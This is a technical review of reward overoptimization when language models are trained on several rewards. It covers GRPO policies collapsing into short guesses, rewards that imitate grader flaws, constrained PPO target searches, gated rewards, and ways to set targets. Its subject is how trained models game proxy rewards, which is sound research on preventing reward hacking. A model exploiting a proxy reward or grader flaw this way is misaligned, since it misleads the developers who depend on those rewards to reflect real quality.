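| Behavior | Correct and short | Short only | Correct only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Worked solution | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Unhelpful response | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this model η is the chance of earning both rewards at once, and ρ is the chance that a worked solution is correct when it doesn't earn both. Suppose the combined reward is symmetric, meaning that it gives the same value m for either reward alone, and that earning neither gives a lower value b. A guess then beats a worked solution by an average of

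(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(m − b)

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and the two rewards averaged, a guess earns 0.55 and a worked solution 0.505. The guess scores higher because it always earns the brevity reward, even though it is correct only 10 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the worked solution.

Li and colleagues prove that, from any starting policy, GRPO then converges to guessing, but convergence can be slow. In a simulation with these values, worked solutions started at 45 percent and guesses at 5 percent. The share of worked solutions rose at first, and guesses took 10,235 updates to reach 99 percent.

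The theorem is narrower than the paper's experiments because it uses the expected update instead of sampled groups and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. It also requires a symmetric combination of rewards, so it does not cover a constrained method whose multiplier changes the weight on one reward. The theorem does not establish which behavior is better. If a developer values correctness at w_P and brevity at w_A, the worked solution is better only when ρw_P is greater than w_A. A quick guess could be the sensible response to a very hard problem.

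A smaller fixed weight on brevity may not solve the problem, because GRPO normalizes the summed rewards within each group. Groups with no correct answers are common on hard prompts, and in those groups a brevity weight of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as a weight of 1.

### A floor on brevity

In one set of experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on difficult math problems for 500 steps. They paired a reward for correctness with one of two other rewards. The first favors responses under 200 tokens, which a developer might reasonably want. The second favors negative final answers, which imitates a flaw in an automatic grader. Only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative answer, so this reward almost always conflicts with correctness.

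Their constrained baseline maximized correctness with a floor of 0.5 on the average of the second reward:

reward = R_P + νR_A

ν ← max(0, ν + 0.05 · (0.5 − average R_A))

R_P is the reward for correctness, R_A is the second reward, and the multiplier ν starts at 0.5. The researchers present this as a version of the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, but unlike μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, it has no KL term, sets no target for correctness, and lets R_A rise above its floor without limit.

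The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on new problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average tokens | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward | Share of negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.005 |
| correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.039 |
| equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 1.000 |
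| weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.041 |
| floor of 0.5 on the second reward | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.919 |
| gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.041 |

With the brevity reward, the constrained run did no better than simple addition. Every response was short, and only 20.6 percent were correct. The policy trained with the gate, Li and colleagues' own method, met the same floor, and 70.5 percent of its responses were short and 43.8 percent were correct. The target therefore allowed a much better policy, which the constrained run did not find.

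The multiplier's behavior suggests why. As short responses became more common, ν fell to zero within about 20 steps, and the rest of the run rewarded only correctness. By then the policy was probably guessing without showing any work almost every time. GRPO can only reinforce responses it samples, so if a group contains no worked solutions, the correctness reward can only favor lucky guesses. Normalizing the summed rewards would have made this worse while ν was above zero.

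This result is evidence against Li and colleagues' implementation of the floor, and it shows a danger of letting a multiplier respond only after a reward has overshot. It is weaker evidence against the objectives in the dialogue experiment. The KL term in μ-PPO would pull the policy back toward the reference policy, whose responses average almost 500 tokens. An exact target, as in ξ-PPO, could give brevity a negative weight. Either might prevent the collapse, but neither has been tested in this setting.

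Some evidence suggests that a simple repair would not be enough. With equal reward weights, a KL coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and a coefficient of 1 kept the model from learning much. Normalizing the two rewards separately, with equal weights, also led to nine-token guesses. These tests had no changing multiplier, so they don't show how either change would affect a constrained method.

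The low accuracy in the negative-answer experiment was partly due to the target. It required half of all answers to be negative, but only 5 percent of problems have a negative answer, so at least about 45 percent of the answers had to be wrong. No sensible developer would set such a target on purpose. A policy could have met it by giving arbitrary negative answers about 48 percent of the time and otherwise answering like the model trained on correctness alone. That policy would be right in about 26 percent of its attempts. The constrained run was right in only 3.5 percent, so the training procedure made the loss far larger than the target required.

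The constrained method avoided collapse on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters when the brevity limit was 128 tokens. Its accuracy stayed above 60 percent, close to the gate's 65.7 and 62.7 percent, while training on correctness alone reached 76.6 percent on both models. The Llama models solved about half of their problems before training, whereas Qwen3-4B solved 5 percent of its harder set. Worked solutions were therefore much more likely to earn a reward early on, which may have prevented collapse. With the negative-answer reward, though, the constrained method collapsed on both Llama models too.

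### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

The gate, which Li and colleagues call trust-anchored gating, removes the reward for a short wrong answer. It combines the two rewards as

reward = R_P · (1 + λR_A)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a short correct answer earns 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer of any length earns 0, so a guess now earns a reward only if it is right. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO converges to worked solutions in their three-behavior model for any positive λ, as long as ρ > 0 and η < 1. The proof has the same restrictions as the theorem about guessing.

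A stricter rule that rewards only answers that are both correct and short does not work as well as the gate. On Qwen3-4B, it gave a pass@4 of 0.219 with nine-token responses. Under this rule, a long correct solution gets no reward, so training can reinforce only short answers that happen to be right. The gate avoids this by giving partial credit for correctness alone.

On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, the gate reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for simply adding the rewards. Its score was about 5 points below that of training on correctness alone, but its responses were 44 percent shorter. Varying λ from 0.25 to 4 had little effect on Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, which stayed between 25.4 and 28.2 percent. Short, wrong responses earned nothing under the gate, but they still made up 38.6 percent of that model's responses at λ = 1.

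The results for programming problems were similar. The researchers rewarded programs for passing all tests and for running in under 60 milliseconds. Summing the two rewards lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.459 before training to 0.350, because the model learned to write fast programs that were wrong. With the gate, pass@4 was 0.595, about the same as training on correctness alone, and average running time fell from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

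The gate needs one reward to take priority. Li and colleagues choose it by training the initial model on each reward separately for 300 steps and selecting the one that moves the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that training on an exploitable reward quickly produces responses that the initial model would almost never give. This procedure selected correctness in every setting they tried. On Qwen3-4B, the brevity reward moved the policy 4.2 times as far as correctness did. The researchers acknowledge that a reward that moves the policy only slightly may not match what people want, and the method does not yet handle tasks with several equally important goals.

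In all these experiments, the primary reward came from checking responses against a known answer or running program tests. If it came from a learned reward model with its own proxy point, the gate would still stop training from favoring brevity over that reward, but it would not limit how far training raised the reward model's score.

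## Searching for targets with a trusted evaluation

With constrained training, developers search for targets instead of reward weights, and an error in the targets carries over to the trained policy. To measure this effect, Moskovitz and colleagues reran ξ-PPO, the variant with exact targets, setting both targets first 10 percent below and then 10 percent above the joint proxy point of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

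### What a wrong target costs

With the lower targets, 0.207 and 0.432, the evaluation score rose faster at first. The policy reached the targets sooner, so training could begin reducing the KL divergence earlier. The score then leveled off below the level reached with the original targets. With the higher targets, 0.253 and 0.528, training pushed the rewards past the range in which they track quality, and the policy again did worse.

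The bound on ξ-PPO's weights explains why high targets bring overoptimization back. If the policy can't reach either target, both reward weights climb toward their limit of 1, and the KL weight, which is 2 minus their sum, falls toward 0. Training then maximizes the plain sum of the two rewards, which the targets were meant to prevent. The METEOR target of 0.253 was probably out of reach, since runs trained on METEOR alone got no higher than about 0.23.

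Setting a target too low therefore looks safer than setting one that can't be reached. A low target gives up some quality but still limits how far the rewards rise, while an unreachable target doesn't limit them at all.

Lowering the METEOR target by ten percent can also cut the required improvement by about half. If the reference policy scores 0.18, near the bottom of the range in those runs, the original target requires an improvement of 0.05 and the lower one requires 0.027. The test shows that halving the improvement hurts, but not how precisely developers need to know the proxy point. Because the targets for both rewards changed together, it also doesn't show which target matters more.

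ξ-PPO also scored higher with the joint targets than with targets measured on one reward at a time.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) varies a threshold that guides the model's choice of tokens as it writes, without any training. Raising the threshold on one reward made responses win or tie more often on that reward and less often on the other, until the gain leveled off. The threshold that gave a 50 percent win-or-tie rate was −12 in one setup and −0.5 in the other, so a threshold can't simply carry over between setups. Because these results compare scores on the two rewards themselves, they show a trade-off between the rewards but not where a trusted evaluation would peak.

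Even a cautious target may not keep the policy's quality constant. Dai and colleagues chose the most conservative proxy point from several PPO runs as their target, but the gold reward kept changing while the learned reward was held near that target. They trained with ξ-PPO, but clipped the multiplier to between −1 and 1 because tanh made it react too slowly in their short runs. ξ-PPO includes a KL objective, so the lack of one can't explain the drift. The run had probably not settled at the policy with the least divergence.

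### The cost of measuring first

The two-phase procedure used ten runs to find the targets for the dialogue experiment and one more to train the final policy. Each run took 8 to 10 hours on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, so the whole procedure took roughly 90 to 110 hours. About nine-tenths of that time was spent training policies used only to find the targets.

The ten extra runs are affordable with GPT-2 because it is small. Few developers could pay for that many extra runs of a large model, and they can't simply use a smaller model to find the proxy points, because these depend on the starting policy.

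More rewards make the search harder. Each new reward needs its own set of runs, so the number of measurements grows in proportion to the number of rewards, but the amount of data needed to fit a flexible surface grows much faster. For example, a polynomial of degree 10 in N variables has (N + 10)!/(N! · 10!) coefficients. The table compares this number with the number of measurements from five runs per reward and 20 evaluations per run.

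| Rewards | Runs | Measurements | Coefficients at degree 10 | Coefficients at degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 66 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 300 | 286 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 400 | 1,001 | 15 |
| 5 | 25 | 500 | 3,003 | 21 |

With four rewards, the degree-10 surface has more coefficients than measurements, so the data no longer determine it. A quadratic surface has far fewer coefficients and can have only one peak. But in four or five dimensions, the joint maximum may be far from the few paths that single-reward runs trace.

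Most of the compute goes to training a policy for every set of measurements, so a similar search without that step takes little compute. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies best-of-n sampling and two variants of it. In each method, the developer chooses only one number, such as how many responses to sample. The paper's HedgeTune procedure finds the value that maximizes the true reward. If the reward model always conflicts with the true reward, the best choice is to leave the original model's distribution unchanged.

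### NM-PPO: searching during a single run

Moskovitz and colleagues also propose NM-PPO, which searches for targets during training. It uses the Nelder–Mead method from 1965, which optimizes a function without derivatives by comparing its values at a few points. With N rewards, the method keeps N + 1 sets of targets. These form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for two rewards and a tetrahedron for three.

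To try a set of targets, the program trains the current policy toward them with ξ-PPO and then measures the evaluation score. The paper's pseudocode writes its comparisons as if lower scores were better. Restated for a score that should be high, each iteration goes as follows:

1. **Rank.** Order the target sets by score. Call the worst set w and the average of all the others c.
2. **Reflect.** Try r = c + (c − w), which lies on the opposite side of c from w. If r beats the second-worst set but not the best, it replaces w.
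3. **Expand.** If r beats the best set, try c + 2(r − c), which lies twice as far out. If this also beats the old best, it replaces w. Otherwise r does.
4. **Contract.** If r doesn't beat the second-worst set, try the point halfway between c and w. If it beats w, it replaces w.
5. **Shrink.** If the contraction fails too, move every other set halfway toward the best one and score the new sets.

Suppose the current METEOR and intent targets are A = (0.20, 0.46) with an evaluation score of 0.66, B = (0.18, 0.48) with 0.62, and C = (0.17, 0.43) with 0.57. The average of A and B is (0.19, 0.47). Reflecting C through this average gives (0.19, 0.47) + (0.02, 0.04) = (0.21, 0.51), so the program trains the policy toward a METEOR average of 0.21 and an intent average of 0.51. The next step depends on that policy's evaluation score.

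| Score at (0.21, 0.51) | What follows |
|---|---|
| 0.64 | The new set beats B but not A, so it replaces C. |
| 0.68 | The new set beats A, so the program also tries the expansion, (0.23, 0.55). |
| 0.58 | The new set doesn't beat B, so the program tries the contraction, (0.18, 0.45). |

If the contraction scores no better than C, the triangle shrinks toward A. B moves to (0.19, 0.47) and C to (0.185, 0.445).

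Moskovitz and colleagues found that the choice of starting triangle was crucial. When they drew the starting targets from the whole range of possible values, the search led to pairs that the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They instead place the triangle's corners at random offsets from the reference policy's scores.

They also limit each attempt to one eighth of the training steps, because the policy otherwise spent most of its run on targets that were hard or impossible to reach. When the limit expires, the program evaluates the policy even if it hasn't reached the targets, so the best-scoring set of targets may be one that the policy never reached. If every attempt uses its full allowance, the run has time for eight, and the starting triangle takes three of them, which leaves only five for the search. With seven rewards, the eight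 starting corners could use up the entire run.

The program stores the scores of target sets that the policy has reached. If a new set is within 5 percent of a stored one on every reward, the program reuses the old score without further training. This saves time but makes the search coarser. In the example, both sets from the shrink step are within 5 percent of sets already tried, (0.20, 0.46) and (0.18, 0.45). If the policy had reached those earlier sets, the shrink step would give no new information.

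Moskovitz and colleagues ran NM-PPO for 256,000 steps, twice as many as an ordinary run, and report strong final performance. The run took about 20 hours and used less than a fifth of the steps of the two-phase procedure. It also lends some support to the fitted surface, because NM-PPO's triangles moved toward peaks of that surface even though the two relied on different policies. The surface came from policies trained on one reward at a time, while NM-PPO scored policies trained toward pairs of targets.

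The search compares only nearby points, so it can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Of the two searches the paper plots, one ended at a local maximum and the other at the global maximum. Moskovitz and colleagues don't report how often each happened. They suggest trying Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model from all the scores so far and uses it to choose the next attempt.

They also caution that the region of reachable target pairs is fairly small, so one of the starting pairs may already perform reasonably well. The saving in computation is clear, but measuring how much the Nelder–Mead search contributes would require a comparison with random targets near the reference policy's scores, given the same number of steps.

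Another risk is that an attempt with excessive targets may affect the scores of later attempts, because each attempt continues from the previous one's policy. This wouldn't happen if ξ-PPO always reached its ideal solution, which depends only on the targets and the reference policy, but each attempt has at most 32,000 steps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that policies trained onward from an overoptimized policy often failed to recover. Recovery may be easier with ξ-PPO because it pulls the policy back toward the original reference policy, whereas those runs penalized distance from the new starting policy.

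### The circularity objection

Developers need an evaluation they trust to set the targets, unless the targets come from elsewhere, such as human demonstrations. One objection is that developers who have such an evaluation don't need targets, because they could use the evaluation to decide when to stop training, or train on it directly.

Early stopping is a poor substitute for searching for targets when several rewards pass their proxy points at different times. Training directly on the trusted evaluation is a more serious alternative, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every response it samples, whereas a search needs only one average for each set of targets. A few expensive measurements can therefore set a few targets, though they can't supply a training signal. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest occasionally pausing training to collect human evaluations.

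Some evaluations can't score single responses. In the dialogue experiment, a sixth of the evaluation score is vocabulary size, which is a property of a whole collection of replies. A search also has much less room than training to exploit flaws in the evaluation, because it chooses among only 20 policies, while training adjusts millions of parameters.

The number of ratings developers need depends on how much quality differs between the candidate targets. Suppose raters compare each policy's responses with the reference policy's. With n ratings per policy and win rates near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between two policies' win rates is about 0.71/√n. Developers need 200 ratings per policy for a gap of 10 percentage points to equal two standard errors, and 1,250 for a gap of 4 points. Evaluating 20 sets of targets would therefore take 4,000 ratings for a 10-point gap and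 25,000 for a 4-point gap.

The larger total is close to the 30,000 examples from which Dai and colleagues trained their reward models. With that much data, developers could train a better reward model instead. The reply to the objection is therefore strongest when developers need only roughly the right targets. Fine adjustments require a lot of data, but they also matter less, because targets near a smooth peak give almost the same quality.

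The dialogue experiment only partly supports the reply. ξ-PPO beat PPO after the same number of preliminary runs, so the measurements were more useful for setting targets than for setting weights. But Moskovitz and colleagues did not test whether the same measurements would have been more useful for training a better reward model. They also used automatic metrics, which take almost no effort to compute, so they did not test the reply's case, in which each measurement requires human work.

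### When the reward models change

Unlike with a stopping time, developers can use targets for longer runs without measuring again, but only while the reward models stay the same. Developers often retrain reward models on responses from the latest policy.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* simulates four rounds of this process. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the labels and optimized a policy against it. When they kept the data from every round and restarted the policy each time, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed. In the first round, the gold score turned negative at KL divergences above about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, though some overoptimization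 remained.

The study set no targets, and all its reward models were proxies for the same gold model, so it doesn't directly test whether old targets fail. But it suggests they would. If the new reward model tracks quality further than the old one did, a target that was right in the first round stops the policy too early in the fourth.

Scores can also change meaning between rounds, because each round starts the reward model with a new, randomly initialized output layer and preference data determine only the differences between scores. Suppose the reference policy averages 1 on the old reward model and the target is 3. If the retrained model gives every response 2 points more, the reference policy already averages 3, and ξ-PPO would leave it unchanged. If it instead gives every response 2 points less, the average falls to −1, and reaching the target requires twice the original improvement.

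Developers can correct for such a shift by setting the target relative to the reference policy's average. Measuring the improvement in standard deviations, as Khalafi and colleagues do for images, also corrects for a change of scale. Even with both corrections, developers need another search to find the new proxy point. At the scale of the dialogue experiment, four rounds of the two-phase procedure would take about 5.6 million steps, and four rounds of NM-PPO would take about 1 million.

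With several reward models, developers also have to decide which one needs retraining, and a measure of overall quality can mislead them. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, examine tasks in which an answer must meet two requirements, F and M, and a separate model (a verifier) checks F. Developers might test that verifier on fresh answers by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random successful answer above a random failed one, with ties counting as half. Let q be the share of failures that meet F and fail only on M. A perfect verifier of F ranks all the other failures below the successes but gives this group the same score as the successes, so its AUC is

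(1 − q) · 1 + q · ½ = 1 − q/2

As the policy learns to meet F, q approaches 1 and a perfect verifier looks no better than chance. In an experiment with grade-school math problems, training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42 to 98 percent, and the AUC of one verifier that checked the format fell from 0.92 to 0.51. The verifier still separated successful answers from badly formatted ones almost perfectly.

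Retraining a verifier because of such a drop can damage it. Another experiment used verifiers that checked whether heart-signal processing pipelines stayed within limits on time and memory. Retraining on overall success lowered their average AUC for the limits themselves from 1.00 to 0.72. Retraining on labels for the limits alone did not always prevent the loss, because the improved policy produced too few violations to learn from. When Cieślak and Łubiński added outputs from the earlier policy to this training data, the AUC stayed at 1.00. The verifiers were small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, so the size of the effect on large reward models is unknown. In the study of iterated RLHF, however, reward models trained on preference data from all rounds also did better than those trained only on the latest data.

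A new search for targets would only find the point where a reward model damaged in this way stops being useful, and would not repair it. To avoid the damage, developers need to test each reward model against labels for the quality it measures, which adds work to the trusted evaluation.

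## Setting targets without a search

The fitted surface and the Nelder–Mead search both require developers to train many policies and run a trusted evaluation on each. Developers can also set targets from good example responses, the lowest score that people find acceptable, or the KL divergence needed to reach a target. These methods need far less training, but developers first have to express the target in meaningful units.

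### Units for a target

Preference data do not determine a reward model's zero point, which can even differ from one prompt to the next. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer about cooking and subtract 5 from every answer about law and still predict the same preferences, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. The average score therefore depends on the mix of prompts. If the share of cooking prompts rises from 50 to 80 percent and the rest are about law, these offsets raise the average by 3 points even though the policy is the same.

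Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid this by constraining the improvement over the reference policy on the same prompts:

E_π[r(x, y)] − E_π₀[r(x, y)] ≥ b

Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt appears in both averages and cancels. With a fixed reward model and a fixed set of prompts, the relative constraint is the same as an absolute target of b plus the reference policy's average. The choice between them matters when the reward model or the set of prompts changes.

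The target improvement b is still in the reward model's own units. In theory, a given difference in score always means the same level of agreement among annotators, but that holds only if the reward model is well calibrated, and many rewards don't come from comparisons. Khalafi and colleagues measured four image rewards on the pretrained model's images. The last column shows the score half a standard deviation above the average.

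| Reward | Average | Standard deviation | Target of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 5.149 | 0.439 | 5.368 |
| MPS | 5.237 | 3.545 | 7.009 |
| PickScore | 21.155 | 0.655 | 21.482 |
| HPS | 0.2669 | 0.0057 | 0.2698 |

Aesthetic and MPS have nearly the same average, but one more point is 2.3 standard deviations on Aesthetic and only 0.28 on MPS.

Expressing targets in standard deviations of each reward roughly equalizes how far the policy has to move to meet them. If the reference policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution, the least-KL policy shifts the distribution without changing its width, and an improvement of δ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Half a standard deviation requires 0.125 nats and a full one requires 0.5, whatever the reward. Khalafi and colleagues found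 that their models could typically meet floors of up to one standard deviation with little violation.

The standard deviation should come from responses to the same prompt. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point within a prompt, and prompt averages have a standard deviation of 3. The pooled standard deviation is then √10, or about 3.16, so a target of half a standard deviation is an improvement of 1.58 points. Reaching it requires 1.25 nats of KL divergence, ten times as much as the developer intended, because most of the spread came from differences between prompts that no policy can change.

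A percentile also removes the effect of stretching or compressing the scale. Developers can replace each score with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. The average is the policy's win rate against the reference policy according to the reward model, and it starts at 50 percent. If scores are normally distributed, an improvement of half a standard deviation corresponds to a win rate of 64 percent, and an improvement of one standard deviation to 76 percent. This method requires several reference responses per prompt, and it treats a response that narrowly beats all of them the same as one with an extremely high score.

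None of these units tells us where the proxy point is. An improvement of half a standard deviation may be well below it for one reward and above it for another. The standard deviation also depends on the reference policy. If supervised fine-tuning makes the responses more alike and halves the standard deviation of their reward scores, the same nominal target requires half the improvement in raw reward.

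### Targets from demonstrations

Someone who writes a good answer is not trying to raise a reward model's score. The score of that answer therefore shows what the reward model gives to good text that nobody has optimized against it. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use this score as the target. For a prompt x with a demonstration y_d, their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), replaces the reward r(x, y) with

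−(r(x, y) − r(x, y_d))²

RCfD penalizes a response that scores 1 point above the demonstration as much as one that scores 1 point below. Since both scores are for the same prompt, any prompt-specific constant cancels. With several rewards, RCfD computes the squared gap for each one, rescales the gaps to a common average and spread, and adds them. It doesn't need proxy points or a trusted evaluation.

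PPO-SAT also penalizes squared distance from a target, but it uses the same target for all prompts. RCfD sets a separate target for each prompt, so a question on which even good answers score low gets a low target. The squared gap still penalizes variation in the scores of responses to the same prompt.

The first experiment used a reward that is easy to exploit, the average log-probability per token under a frozen language model. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model continued passages from Wikipedia. When PPO maximized this reward, the model wrote repetitive text that scored far above the human continuations. With RCfD, the average reward came within 1 percent of the human average and stayed close even in texts much longer than those in training. The naturalness rating, given by a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model, rose from 0.20 to 0.32, which is still low.

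In the second experiment, the model completed positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the reward came close to its maximum and naturalness fell almost to zero. RCfD's reviews were about as natural as those from supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, and more of them were positive. A well-chosen KL penalty also worked, but choosing its coefficient required a sweep. A coefficient of 0.1 gave the best ratings, while 0.3 came closest to matching the demonstrations' distribution of scores.

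The third experiment, on summarizing Reddit posts, first used a general preference model as the only reward. Rita and colleagues then added a second reward, the negative of the token count, because the summaries were too long. The last four columns are the judge's ratings.

| Method | Preference reward | Tokens | Success | Factuality | Naturalness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
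| before training | 0.45 | 115 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | 44 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| one reward, maximized without KL | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| one reward, RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| two rewards, tuned weighted sum | 4.68 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| two rewards, RCfD | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

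With one reward, RCfD matched the demonstrations' score, but its summaries were more than three times as long as the demonstrations, because anything the reward doesn't measure can still drift. With a second reward for length, RCfD came close to the demonstrations on both score and length. The judge rated the weighted sum's summaries as equally similar to the demonstrations, but Rita and colleagues had to search for the right weight on length to get that result.

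These results show that RCfD can hit two targets without a search over weights, but not that the demonstrations' score is the proxy point. Maximizing the preference reward without a limit raised it to 5.64, and the judge still gave near-perfect ratings, so there was no visible overoptimization to prevent on this task. The demonstrations got lower ratings for success, factuality and naturalness than any reinforcement-learning policy in the table.

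The method also depends on where the demonstrations come from. In the summarization test, each demonstration was the one of two generated summaries that annotators confidently preferred. The preference model was trained partly on the same dataset, so it may have scored those summaries higher than equally good new ones, which would make the targets too high. If the demonstrations are mediocre, RCfD penalizes better responses. Rita and colleagues also acknowledge that the policy inherits any bias in the demonstrations that affects their scores, and that training can use only prompts with a demonstration. They suggest training a model to predict the demonstration's score for other prompts, but leave that to future work.

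RCfD would set its targets too high in the dialogue experiment of Moskovitz and colleagues if the demonstrations were the dataset's own replies. Each reply would be scored against itself, so its METEOR score would be close to 1 and its intent would always be right. Both targets would then be about 1, far above the joint proxy point, and training would amount to raising both rewards without limit. To avoid this, developers would need a second human reply to each conversation, scored against the first.

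### Targets from what people accept

For some qualities, developers only need a model to be good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* builds on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue their main goal and ask only that everything else be acceptable. To set the threshold for harmlessness, the researchers had Zephyr-7B, an ordinary chat model, answer prompts from a safety dataset. They grouped the answers by reward into six equal ranges from −36 to 0 and had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmless. GPT-4 judged about 90 percent of the answers scoring above −12 to be harmless, so the researchers set the threshold at −12.

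This procedure needs only labels on existing responses, so it uses far fewer resources than a search. The estimate may be rough, though. The description suggests that each range held 20 answers, and 18 harmless answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 70 and 97 percent.

The paper's decoding method, SITAlign, applies the threshold at each token in four steps:

1. The baseline model proposes 10 candidate tokens.
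2. For every candidate and every reward, a model already aligned to some reward completes the response, and the reward model scores the result. This estimates the final score that the candidate would lead to.
3. A quadratic approximation gives the multipliers directly, with no iterative updates.
4. The program samples a token with probability proportional to π_BL(z) · exp(Σ λᵢQᵢ(z)/β), where π_BL is the baseline model, Qᵢ(z) is the estimated final score on reward i after token z, λᵢ is the multiplier (1 for the main reward) and β controls how closely the choice follows the baseline.

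The floor applies to the expected score of the response in progress, whereas the training constraints apply to an average over all prompts. Estimating that expected score takes a lot of computation. With two rewards, a 100-token answer needs 2,000 completions even if each estimate uses only one.

In a comparison with MOD, which combines models using fixed weights during decoding, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate on helpfulness was 22.3 percent higher on the safety dataset, with helpfulness as the main goal. With a floor on humor, the improvement in helpfulness was about 10 percent. MOD scored higher on the constrained qualities, as expected, because SITAlign required only a 50 percent win-or-tie rate on those. A different weight might have brought MOD to the same balance, so the results support thresholds as a way to specify the balance more than they show that fixed weights can't reach it.

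An acceptable reward level is not necessarily a proxy point. Harmlessness may keep improving as the reward rises well above −12, or it may start to fall before the reward reaches −12 if the policy's responses exploit the reward model.

The 90 percent figure also describes ordinary answers, and optimization can change the mix. Suppose 10 percent of the answers above −12 are harmful, and these are detailed instructions that the helpfulness model scores highly. If the weight on helpfulness makes these answers five times as likely relative to the rest, the harmful share rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36 percent, with every answer still above the threshold. An average of −12 can also include answers far below the threshold. A policy that scores 0 on half its answers and −24 on the other half averages −12, but the 90 percent figure does not apply to the answers at −24.

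SITAlign puts no limit on the main reward, so it can still overoptimize helpfulness. The paper does not establish whether satisficing reduces overoptimization at all.

### The price of a target

When training minimizes KL divergence subject to reward targets, each multiplier is the extra divergence per unit of target. A reward that is either 1 or 0 makes this easy to calculate. If the reference policy earns the reward with probability p and the target is q, the least-KL policy has

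KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

λ = log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))

and λ is the slope of the first formula as q changes. For a starting rate of 0.3:

| Target | KL divergence (nats) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.339 | 1.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.794 | 3.04 |
| 0.99 | 1.139 | 5.44 |

Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 triples the improvement over the starting value of 0.3 but multiplies the divergence by about nine. One more percentage point adds about 0.009 nats near 0.5 and about 0.031 near 0.9. The divergence never exceeds log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, but the rate at which it rises with the target grows without limit as the target approaches 1.

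Developers can estimate the multipliers before training. Huang and colleagues sample responses from the reference policy once, score them, and calculate the best multipliers from those scores, reusing the same sample for different target improvements. Their objective includes a main reward, but the method also applies to the least-KL problem, where developers can weight each sampled response by exp(λr) and find the λ at which the weighted average reward meets the target. Multipliers for demanding targets are harder to estimate this way because the sample contains few high-scoring responses. With 128 responses per prompt, as in one of their illustrations, the reweighted sample can't represent a divergence above log 128, or 4.85 nats.

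Multipliers read off a finished run are less dependable. In one of Khalafi and colleagues' runs with floors of half a standard deviation, the saturation reward ended 0.06 below its floor with a multiplier of only 0.006. If that floor were so easy to meet, the model should have met it, so training had probably not settled. Multipliers still help identify which constraints are hard. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) trained a model to predict the multiplier for constraints it had not seen, then enforced those constraints. Constraints with larger predicted multipliers tended to change the objective more, clearly on handwritten digits and less sharply on FLORA-Bench, which has more varied tasks.

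### Relaxing expensive targets

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, use prices to correct requirements that turn out to be too strict. The developer proposes a target for each constraint and a cost h(u) for relaxing it by u. Training then minimizes the original objective plus the relaxation cost. At the solution,

h′(u) = λ

so training relaxes a constraint until relaxing it slightly more would cost as much as it saves. The algorithm adds one update to the usual loop. It increases u while the multiplier is above h′(u), decreases u while the multiplier is below it, and measures the gap from the relaxed target.

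With a quadratic cost h(u) = cu²/2, the relaxation is λ/c, in proportion to the price, as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also derives. Applying this to the 0-or-1 reward with c = 10 gives:

| Proposed floor | KL | Relaxed floor | KL after relaxing | Multiplier after relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 1.79 |
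| 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 2.15 |

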